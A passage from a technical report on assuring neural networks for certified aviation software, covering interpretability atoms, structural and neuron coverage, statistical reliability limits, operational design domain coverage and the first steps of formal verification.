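The next step is to separate atoms that reflect the runway ("content") from those that reflect the look of the picture ("style"). The images come from two simulators and two satellite-image services. An atom that appears about equally often in all four sources probably responds to something they share, such as the runway, while one that appears mainly in a single source probably responds to that source's colours or textures. Valentin and colleagues rank the atoms by how much their frequency varies between sources and label the half that varies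 least as content. In the examples they show, content atoms respond to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style atoms respond to rendering artefacts and textures.

They then estimate how much the final stage relies on each atom by multiplying how strongly the stage responds to the atom by how strongly the atom is present on average. Over five training runs, content atoms accounted for 82% of the total, plus or minus 5 percentage points.

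A high content share does not establish that a network is accurate enough. A second version of the network, which had not been pretrained on other images, scored 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the first version's score. But its median error on the test images was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first version, and an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

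The atoms can also be used to check images in flight. Valentin and colleagues built a detector that looks for 34 of the 512 atoms and rejects the image if too few are present. They tested it on images that contained the runway and on crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. Given one image of each kind, the detector would rank the runway image higher about 96% of the time. About 78% of the atoms it selected were content atoms, compared with 50% for a random choice. The test was fairly easy, because a system in service would also have to handle runways that are in the frame but hard to see.

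This method comes closer to a real trace than linking requirements to data or to the whole model. If an atom responds to runway markings, a reviewer can connect it to the requirement to locate the runway. An atom that responds to one simulator's textures has no such connection, so it may indicate extraneous behaviour.

The reliability of the labels depends on the choice of image sources. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content. Valentin and colleagues calculated the network's reliance on content but have not confirmed it by removing atoms one at a time to see whether the predicted corners move. They studied one task and one type of network.

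They do not specify which atoms the task requires, and leave this to future work. Without that specification, a reviewer cannot notice that an atom is missing, so a forgotten requirement would go undetected. The review could also miss extraneous behaviour, either because it lies in the variation that the atoms do not explain or because the reliance score is an average. A style atom that appeared in one image in 100,000 and caused large errors in the corner positions would barely change the 82%.

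## Structural coverage

Structural coverage gives developers another chance to find code that implements no requirement. A tool records which parts of the program run during the requirements-based tests, and the developers investigate the parts that never ran. For example, if every test of the fuel system took place at cruising altitude, the tool would show that the stray command to open the valve at low altitude had never run. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, such a gap can indicate shortcomings in the tests, shortcomings in the requirements, or unintended functionality.

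### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Suppose a warning light should come on when the left tank or the right tank is low:

```c
if (left_low || right_low) warn();
```

Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage also requires the whole expression in brackets to come out both true and false. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For each measure, the table gives tests that suffice, with the left tank's condition first, and a fault that those tests would miss.

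| Measure | Levels | Sufficient tests | A fault they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A, B, C | (true, false) | The light is always on |
| Decision | A, B | (true, false), (false, false) | The code ignores the right tank |
| MC/DC | A | (true, false), (false, true), (false, false) | The light stays off when both tanks are low |

Testing every combination would catch all three faults, but n conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites a study of five avionics units in which two expressions had at least 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

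Developers must close a coverage gap with tests written from the requirements, not from the unexecuted code. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that someone who writes tests from the code tends to take the code's own output as the expected result. Such a test would confirm that the valve opens at low altitude without checking whether it should.

Achieving structural coverage is labor-intensive. Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, estimate that engineers spend an average of two days per function developing, debugging and reviewing tests against low-level requirements.

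### Full coverage from one test

A neural network can reach full coverage almost for free. Take a network with two units that should compute the distance between two numbers, |x₁ − x₂|:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The inference code runs both units through one loop and reads their weights from the tables w and v:

```c
out = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
    s = w[i][0]*x1 + w[i][1]*x2;
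    if (s > 0) h = s; else h = 0;
    out = out + v[i]*h;
}
```

With the input (2, 1), s is 1 for the first unit, so the program takes the first branch. For the second unit s is −1, so it takes the other branch. The output is 1, which is correct. Every statement has run and every decision has been both true and false. Since each decision contains only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC.

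Now suppose training produced a wrong sign in v, so the network computes h₁ − h₂. The same test still gives 1 and achieves full coverage, but for the input (1, 2) the network returns −1 instead of 1.

A programmer could make the same mistake in conventional code:

```c
if (x1 > x2) out = x1 - x2;
else         out = x1 - x2;   /* should be x2 - x1 */
```

Here the input (2, 1) does not run the second line. The coverage tool reports this, so the tester goes back to the requirement and adds a case such as (1, 2), which produces the −1. In the network, the fault is a number in a table, and the loop reads the whole table on every input.

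Larger networks behave the same way. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a finding that one random input covered 100% of a network's code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can be enough. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet the structural coverage objectives but that the result is not representative, so developers need additional activities to detect unintended functionality.

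Coverage remains useful for the inference code, though it gives no information about the network's weights. For example, it would show that the helicopter weight estimator had never been run in a test with a damaged weight file.

Coverage also depends on how the programmer writes the code. Without the loop, each unit would have its own "if" statement, and the input (2, 1) would cover only two of the four branches. A tester would need a case like (1, 2) to reach the others, although the program would do the same arithmetic as the version with the loop. Researchers have tried to build a measure on this idea by treating each unit of the network as a separate piece of code.

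### Activation patterns

A unit here is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" when the max function replaces the sum with zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. In a small example from *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer, so the pattern there is on, off, on.

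As long as the pattern stays the same, the max functions have no further effect and the network computes one linear formula. In the distance network, the pattern on–off gives x₁ − x₂ and the pattern off–on gives x₂ − x₁. A pattern resembles a path through a conventional program, so a thorough tester might want to try every pattern.

Testing every pattern of on and off units is infeasible for the same reason as testing every combination of conditions. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though many of them cannot occur. In the distance network, for example, h₁ and h₂ can never both be on, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

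When a network has few inputs, most patterns are impossible. The 20 units in the first layer of the fuel-flow network have about a million conceivable patterns, but geometry limits four inputs to at most 6,196 of them. A camera image supplies thousands of inputs, and when a layer has no more units than inputs, geometry may not rule out any pattern. Even if testers could list the possible patterns, they would need an input that produces each one and an independent source for the right answer.

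### Neuron coverage and its successors

MC/DC was a compromise between weak coverage criteria and testing every combination of conditions. From 2017 on, researchers looked for a similar compromise for neural networks. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. It is the counterpart of statement coverage but is harder to satisfy than coverage of the code. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

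Neuron coverage would help a tester find the wrong sign in the distance network. The input (2, 1) turns on only h₁, so coverage is 50%. The tester would look for an input that turns on h₂, try something like (1, 2), and find the fault.

Finer measures soon followed. One, k-multisection coverage, divides each unit's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

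Other researchers adapted MC/DC by treating a unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as conditions, as *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. One version, sign-sign coverage, needs two tests for each pair of connected units. Between the two tests, the earlier unit must switch on or off, the other units in its layer must not switch, and the later unit must switch too. The fuel-flow network has 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs between its hidden layers. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage.

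The analogy with MC/DC is looser than the name suggests. In conventional software, a tester can check the effect of a condition against a requirement that someone chose, such as that a low right tank should turn on the warning light. No one chose whether unit 7 of a trained network should switch unit 12, so a tester who observes that it does cannot tell whether it should.

A more immediate problem with neuron coverage is that the percentage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured 100% coverage for the language model BERT at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and also reports faulty behaviour found after coverage was complete.

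Tests can pass and reach 100% neuron coverage but still miss an error. Suppose training gave the distance network h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) and left everything else correct. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both correctly return 1, and together they activate both units, so neuron coverage is 100%. But the input (3, 1) returns 3 instead of 2.

Structural coverage would not reveal the same error in conventional code either, because executing a line does not show that it is correct. But a reviewer of that code could find the mistake by comparing the expression 2x₁ − 3x₂ with the requirement. No reviewer can check the weights of a network of useful size this way.

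### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most experiments on neuron coverage have examined whether test sets with higher coverage contain or reveal more errors. Many of these experiments use adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title, and later studies support it.

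*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a photo classifier and compared each set's sign-sign coverage with its share of adversarial images. The rank correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. None of the five simpler coverage measures that were also tested showed even a moderate positive correlation.

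*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults instead of adversarial images. It tried seven coverage measures on six combinations of model and dataset, with test sets of five sizes, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

Ren and colleagues studied the question in language models, including Llama-2 and T5. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the model give a wrong answer, while others, such as "Htow" for "How", did not.

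Adding altered texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount whether or not they caused errors. In Llama-type models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the texts that caused errors and by 21.6 points with those that did not. Over all measures and models, the errors accounted for only about 0.32% of additional coverage. The measures were therefore responding mostly to new text rather than to errors.

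A program also used coverage to search for errors. It made random changes to 1,000 texts and kept any changed text that raised coverage, so that it could be changed further. The table shows how many of 10,000 new texts the models misclassified.

| Search guided by | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
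| All three | 2,045 |

Searches using neuron coverage alone found about as many errors as random changes did, but searches using all three measures found 29% more. That gain is useful for finding faults, though the figure may overstate the advantage because the comparison fixed the number of texts and not the computing time. The search with all three measures took about 265 seconds, and a random search could have used some of that time to try more texts.

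Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by how many errors a test set reveals. A test set of only extreme cases may reveal many errors but leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so it ought to have low coverage. This objection is fair, and it weakens the evidence from the negative correlation reported in 2020. But supporters of neuron coverage still have to explain what high coverage establishes.

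Kim and colleagues also show that a new measure can easily lose the basic properties of coverage. They examined Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 that has no thresholds and instead calculates how widely the units' outputs vary. If a unit gives +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Two more tests that give +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so adding tests can lower the score.

The measure ignores any test that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

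Another experiment used 101 deliberately faulty versions of image classifiers. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images, which Neural Coverage had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that researchers cannot assume which of two test sets is better and then grade coverage measures against that ranking.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage measures. It lists the connection between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

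### Unintended behaviour with no code of its own

For certification, developers need structural coverage to find errors and also to expose behaviour that no requirement specifies. Few of these experiments directly address unspecified behaviour.

In conventional software, an unintended function usually has its own code, like the stray line in the fuel system. If the tests never trigger the function, that code doesn't run, and the coverage tool reports it. In a neural network, unintended behaviour can come from the same parts as intended behaviour. In the network that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the same unit gives the right answer for (2, 1) and the wrong answer for (3, 1). No part of the network is idle, so a coverage tool has nothing to report.

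Sometimes a network contains a unit that the tests never activate. Suppose the distance network had a third unit, max(0, x₁ − 100), which added to the output. Tests with x₁ at or below 100 would never activate it, and neuron coverage would reveal this. This is the closest neuron coverage comes to serving the purpose of structural coverage in conventional software.

The engineer's next step is much harder than with conventional code, though. Someone who finds an unused line can read it and decide whether to delete it, add a test or write a missing requirement. In a large image network, the engineer can't read the purpose of a unit that stays inactive during testing. It might respond to a rare kind of fog, or it might be an accident of training. Deleting it would not change any test result, but the engineer would not know whether this removed a fault or a response that the aircraft will need.

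The engineer could instead search for an input that activates the unit, but that means writing a test from the structure, which DO-178C's approach to coverage tries to prevent. The test also needs a known correct answer. According to Guo and colleagues, testers of classifiers compare the network's answer for an altered input with its answer for the original. If the two should agree but differ, the testers count a failure. This checks whether small changes to the input alter the network's answer, but it does not show what the unit is for.

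The FAA has avoided part of the difficulty by defining the term differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in meetings with industry the agency described intended behaviour as the output for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as the output for inputs outside it. Developers can check this much more easily, because software can test whether an input is within declared limits. But if (1, 2) lies inside the ODD, the network that returns −1 for it is showing intended behaviour with a large error. The definition therefore replaces the search for unrequested functions with a question about accuracy, which developers have to answer with other evidence.

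The joint committee writing the new aviation standard still lists unintended behaviour among its concerns. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee considers such behaviour harder to predict and detect with conventional methods when a system learns from data, and it lists gaps in the training data as one cause.

No structural measure proposed so far does for a neural network's weights what statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC do for conventional code. Those measures work because unrequested functions tend to leave code that requirements-based tests don't run, and people can read that code, but developers of networks can't rely on either condition.

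Neuron coverage may still be useful as a rough measure of a test set's variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied sets of texts with sets of near-copies, and coverage ranked them as expected in 44 of 56 cases. But tagging images by condition, as the developers of the runway-sign classifier did, shows more directly whether the tests include enough fog or snow.

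## Requirements-based testing and the limits of sampling

DO-178C calls for two kinds of requirements-based test. Normal-range tests use inputs expected in service, and robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a value outside the permitted range or data from a failed sensor. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so they need a reason to believe that the results also hold for the rest.

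### Equivalence classes

For conventional software, the usual reason is that a program treats many inputs alike. Testers group such inputs into an equivalence class and let one test stand for the whole class. In the fuel system, imbalances up to 200 kg form one class and larger imbalances form another. Sun and colleagues explain that testers also try values just below, on and just above each boundary, because errors tend to occur there. Testers might therefore try 199, 200 and 201 kg, plus 350 kg to represent the larger imbalances.

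The 350 kg test is evidence about 400 kg only if the code treats the two alike. Reviewers can check this by reading the code, which only compares the imbalance with 200. Structural coverage would normally reveal any special treatment of imbalances near 400 kg. The assumption can still fail, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers cannot assume continuity in software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee.

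Neither reviewers nor coverage tools can check the assumption for a trained network. The requirement for the distance network puts the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the same class because the first number is larger in both, but the faulty version with 2x₁ − 3x₂ gives the correct answer only for (2, 1).

Inputs that share an activation pattern form a kind of equivalence class, because the network applies the same linear formula to all of them. If the network has two input variables, three well-chosen tests within a pattern determine its formula. However, there are too many patterns to test, and they need not match any distinction in the requirements.

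### Testing as estimation

Testers can instead treat their tests as a random sample, much as pollsters do. Suppose a network fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it will meet in service, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same conditions. The probability that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If np = 3, this probability is about 5%. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

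p ≤ 3/n

To show that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one fails. The same formula gives the number of failure-free hours needed to show that the failure rate per hour is below a given limit. The table applies it to the FAA's targets for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

| Rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
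|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

These are minimum figures, and a developer who relies on them will often reject a good network. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 inputs, a network that fails once in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends power analysis, a standard way to choose a sample size at which good products will usually pass. Here, an 80% chance of passing requires about 20,000 tests. Since labelling that many real examples takes a long time, the paper suggests generating some of the examples by simulation.

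Many networks will make some errors in testing, and then Hoeffding's inequality is more useful. It states that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 independent test images, ε is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. If the network misread 2% of the images, its true error rate is at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.12 points would take a million images. The formula also assumes that the developers chose the network before they saw the test results. If they try 20 networks on the same images and keep the best, part of its score may be luck, and the margin rises to 1.7 points.

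Sampling can also test a whole manoeuvre. *SAVER* (2024) examines a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using images from a wing-mounted camera. The simulated aircraft starts five metres from the centreline, pointing ten degrees off, and must get within one metre of the line in 100 metres of runway. To support a 90% probability of success with 99.9% confidence, one statistical method needs 381 simulated runs and another needs 126. These numbers are small because a 90% probability of success is a modest claim. The claim is also narrow, since the starting position is fixed and the randomness comes from noise in the camera image. The result would not cover another runway or a wet surface.

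### Correlated frames and changed conditions

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in less than six minutes, but the frames are not independent tests, because a network that misses the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 100 landings, with 100 frames each. In the worst case, all the frames from one landing succeed or fail together, so there are only 100 independent trials, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 to 12 percentage points. If frames from the same landing end up in both the training data and the test data, the test also partly measures how well the network has memorized that landing.

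A difference between test conditions and operating conditions can cause a larger error in the measured failure rate. For example, a network might fail on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of snowy ones. If 1% of the test images show snow, the measured failure rate will be about 0.15%. An airline that flies in snow 20% of the time will see a rate of about 1.1%, roughly seven times higher. Adding a million test images with the same proportion of snow would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but no closer to the airline's rate.

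Testers who have measured the failure rate in each condition separately can recalculate the overall rate for a new mixture of conditions, as in this example. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) builds reliability models for learned components on a similar division of the inputs. But testers cannot calculate the failure rate for an untested condition this way. Littlewood and Strigini noted the same limit for ordinary software, whose reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

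### The ultra-reliability argument

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical aircraft systems. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

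They then examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

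A second approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot rule out rare joint failures, because observing them would take as long as testing the whole system.

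This objection also applies to the runway-sign classifier, whose developers added a second, dissimilar network. Both networks might misread a sign half covered in snow, and the developers would need an enormous number of tests to show that this almost never happens.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the program should therefore be given an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. To be more confident than that, the observer needs strong evidence from outside testing.

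Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover the 10¹⁰ hours in 1.3 years. The helicopter weight estimator comes close to meeting these conditions, because it runs at takeoff and must finish within a millisecond. A computer could replay three million takeoffs in under an hour, but someone would first have to record that many takeoffs with known weights. The 2,110 test samples for the current version could at best show a failure probability below 0.14%.

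Simulation can supply more test cases. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the source of the correct answers.

### Whether networks are worse off

The argument applies to all software, yet authorities approve level A programs that nobody has tested for three billion hours. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, extend Rushby's earlier answer, the chance that software is perfect, to the life of a fleet. Let q be that chance, and let p be the probability of failure per flight if the program is imperfect. Then the probability that it survives n flights is

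P(survival) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving q. If meeting the DO-178C objectives justifies q = 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing in the life of the fleet, however many flights the fleet makes.

Authorities also want some protection in case the program is faulty. Flight tests might provide a thousand flights, while a successful aircraft type makes a hundred million or more. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification initially requires confidence only in the first six months or so, when the fleet is small. If those flights go well, they support a prediction for the next period, when more aircraft will be flying. When q is above 0.9, the prediction is well above the minimum set by q if the flights already completed make up more than a tenth of the total.

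A network known to make dangerous errors has q = 0, so only the second term is left. If it fails on average once in 10,000 flights, it has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without failing and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of completing 100,000. A requirement that permits some errors would not solve this, because the network could fully meet it and still be badly wrong on a particular flight.

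The ultra-reliability argument counts more heavily against networks than against ordinary software because network developers depend much more on sampling, which the argument shows to be inadequate. Developers of ordinary software can offer evidence that the program has no faults. A proof about every input in a region could narrow this gap.

The gap may also be smaller than the formula suggests, because nobody has measured q. Rushby and colleagues proposed, for instance, asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence that recommended development practices work. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities "are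 so often wrong".

Sampling is feasible for less critical functions. A test of three thousand failure-free hours is practical, and it gives the authority a measured failure rate, which meeting the DO-178C objectives does not. Other industries already use such tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

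### Defining the operational design domain

Even a modest statistical claim needs a definition of the conditions it covers, which for a learned component is the operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as altitude and visibility, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on one another, as landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can often write down the ranges, but many of the dependencies are nearly impossible to define in advance.

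Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore derive the domain from recorded data. Their method surrounds each recorded state with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines these functions into one score for any new state x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A state belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold. A trial reported in January 2026 used two prototype neural networks for collision avoidance. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them on horizontal manoeuvres. The threshold was set so that it should exclude at most 10% of future states like the recorded ones.

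More than 99% of the validation states that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid states for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain. Such a conservative method is useful in a monitor that warns when an aircraft enters unfamiliar conditions, but it would be a poor way to decide what to test, since the conditions it leaves out may be the ones that most need testing. Christensen and colleagues stress that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears often in the recordings would end up inside the ODD.

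### Measuring coverage of the domain

EASA wants developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but its guidance does not settle how to measure that coverage. In April 2026, another DLR team proposed dividing each ODD parameter into bins and requiring at least one test in every relevant combination of bins (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*).

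They tried this on the vertical system, which has five inputs: the height difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins), and the previous advice (9 bins). This gives 55,296,000 combinations. The simulated intruder always flew level, so they gave its vertical speed a single bin. They did the same for the previous advice, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 combinations.

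Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that could not lead to a near-collision, which means a vertical separation below 100 feet. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so with t minutes left before the closest point, only height differences up to 100 + 3,200t feet can lead to one. At ten seconds, the limit is about 630 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. Their existing data had nearly two million rows but covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. They had not collected the data for this purpose, and the method lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

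The exclusions deserve as much scrutiny as the percentage. By far the largest reduction came from limiting two inputs to a single bin each, so full coverage would not include climbing intruders or all nine possible previous advisories. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also debatable, because a wrong command from the network could turn them towards each other.

Covering a bin also does not show that the network behaves correctly throughout it. Running one test per bin again relies on the equivalence-class assumption, now applied to a box about 30 feet high and one second long. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage shows only that a bin has been exercised, and that nearby inputs may diverge inside the network.

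Tests can also reach nearly every bin but in the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examined this problem in August. They compared the share of data in each bin, Q, with the share that it should have, P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

If the shares match, D is 0. If half of all flights take place in fog but only a tenth of the test images show it, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. They treat a D of 0.5 or more as a failure. Their second measure, Cramér's V, is based on the chi-squared statistic but corrects for the size of the dataset, and its failure threshold is 0.4. The ordinary chi-squared test was useless because, with so much data, it flagged even negligible differences as significant.

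| Parameter | Bins covered | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest point (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Height difference | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The height data reached most bins but clustered within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread out to 2,800 feet. The two measures give different results for how serious this mismatch is, and their thresholds are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits. The targets came from engineering assumptions, so a failure to match them may mean that the data are unsuitable or that the assumptions were wrong. Stefani and colleagues checked each parameter separately and assumed their datasets were independent. For a real approval, developers would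 need evidence of how often each condition and combination of conditions occurs in service.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) tested a wider range of methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked for two years to find practical ways to assess data, generalisation and robustness. They tried these on speech recognition for air traffic control, the detection of damage to aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

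For generalisation, they examined bounds on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. The simplest such bound treats training as a choice among N possible networks. It has to allow for the luckiest of them, so Hoeffding's margin becomes

√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

The fuel-flow network has 541 weights and biases. If each is a 32-bit number, N is 2 to the power of 17,312, and ln N is about 12,000. With a million independent training examples, the margin is 7.7 percentage points. For a network with a million weights, it would be 333 points, which sets no limit. The project also tried more refined bounds, which were similarly precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better scores to networks that generalised worse.

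Average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of cases the errors fall in. The damage detector had a 95% accuracy target, and the consortium asked how the other 5% of cases would be distributed. A detector could meet that target but miss every instance of lightning damage, if such damage were rare enough in the test data.

The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools it tried could isolate even some of these factors, so experts still had to interpret the results. Completeness is hard to measure objectively because doing so requires knowing the full range of what can happen. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because a representative dataset contains very few rare events, but a network may need many examples of them to learn the right response.

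The MLEAP consortium concluded that developers can usually verify a network's robustness only near individual inputs, and can check the whole domain only in some cases with few input variables. Exhaustive sampling soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Formal methods could avoid this problem because a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but the consortium found few tools that could handle large networks.

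## Formal proof in place of testing

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out what a proof about a network has to show. Given a network Φ, a region of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, a verifier has to show that

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

Huang and colleagues call the strongest kind of result a Boolean guarantee. The tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, an input that violates it. Unlike a statistical estimate, a proof does not depend on how often each input occurs in service.

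### Bounding the output

The distance network, which adds h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose x₁ lies between 3 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, so the output should stay between 1 and 3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, so h₁ does too.
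2. x₂ − x₁ lies between −3 and −1, so h₂ is 0.
3. The output therefore lies between 1 and 3.

This proves the requirement for infinitely many inputs. The same steps would expose the faulty version with 2x₁ − 3x₂, which passed two tests with full neuron coverage. The output of its first unit ranges from 0 to 5, and the input (4, 1) does produce 5.

Interval bounds are often too loose, however. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the true output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and adds the two upper limits to get 2, because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large. The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true ones.

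### Splitting into cases

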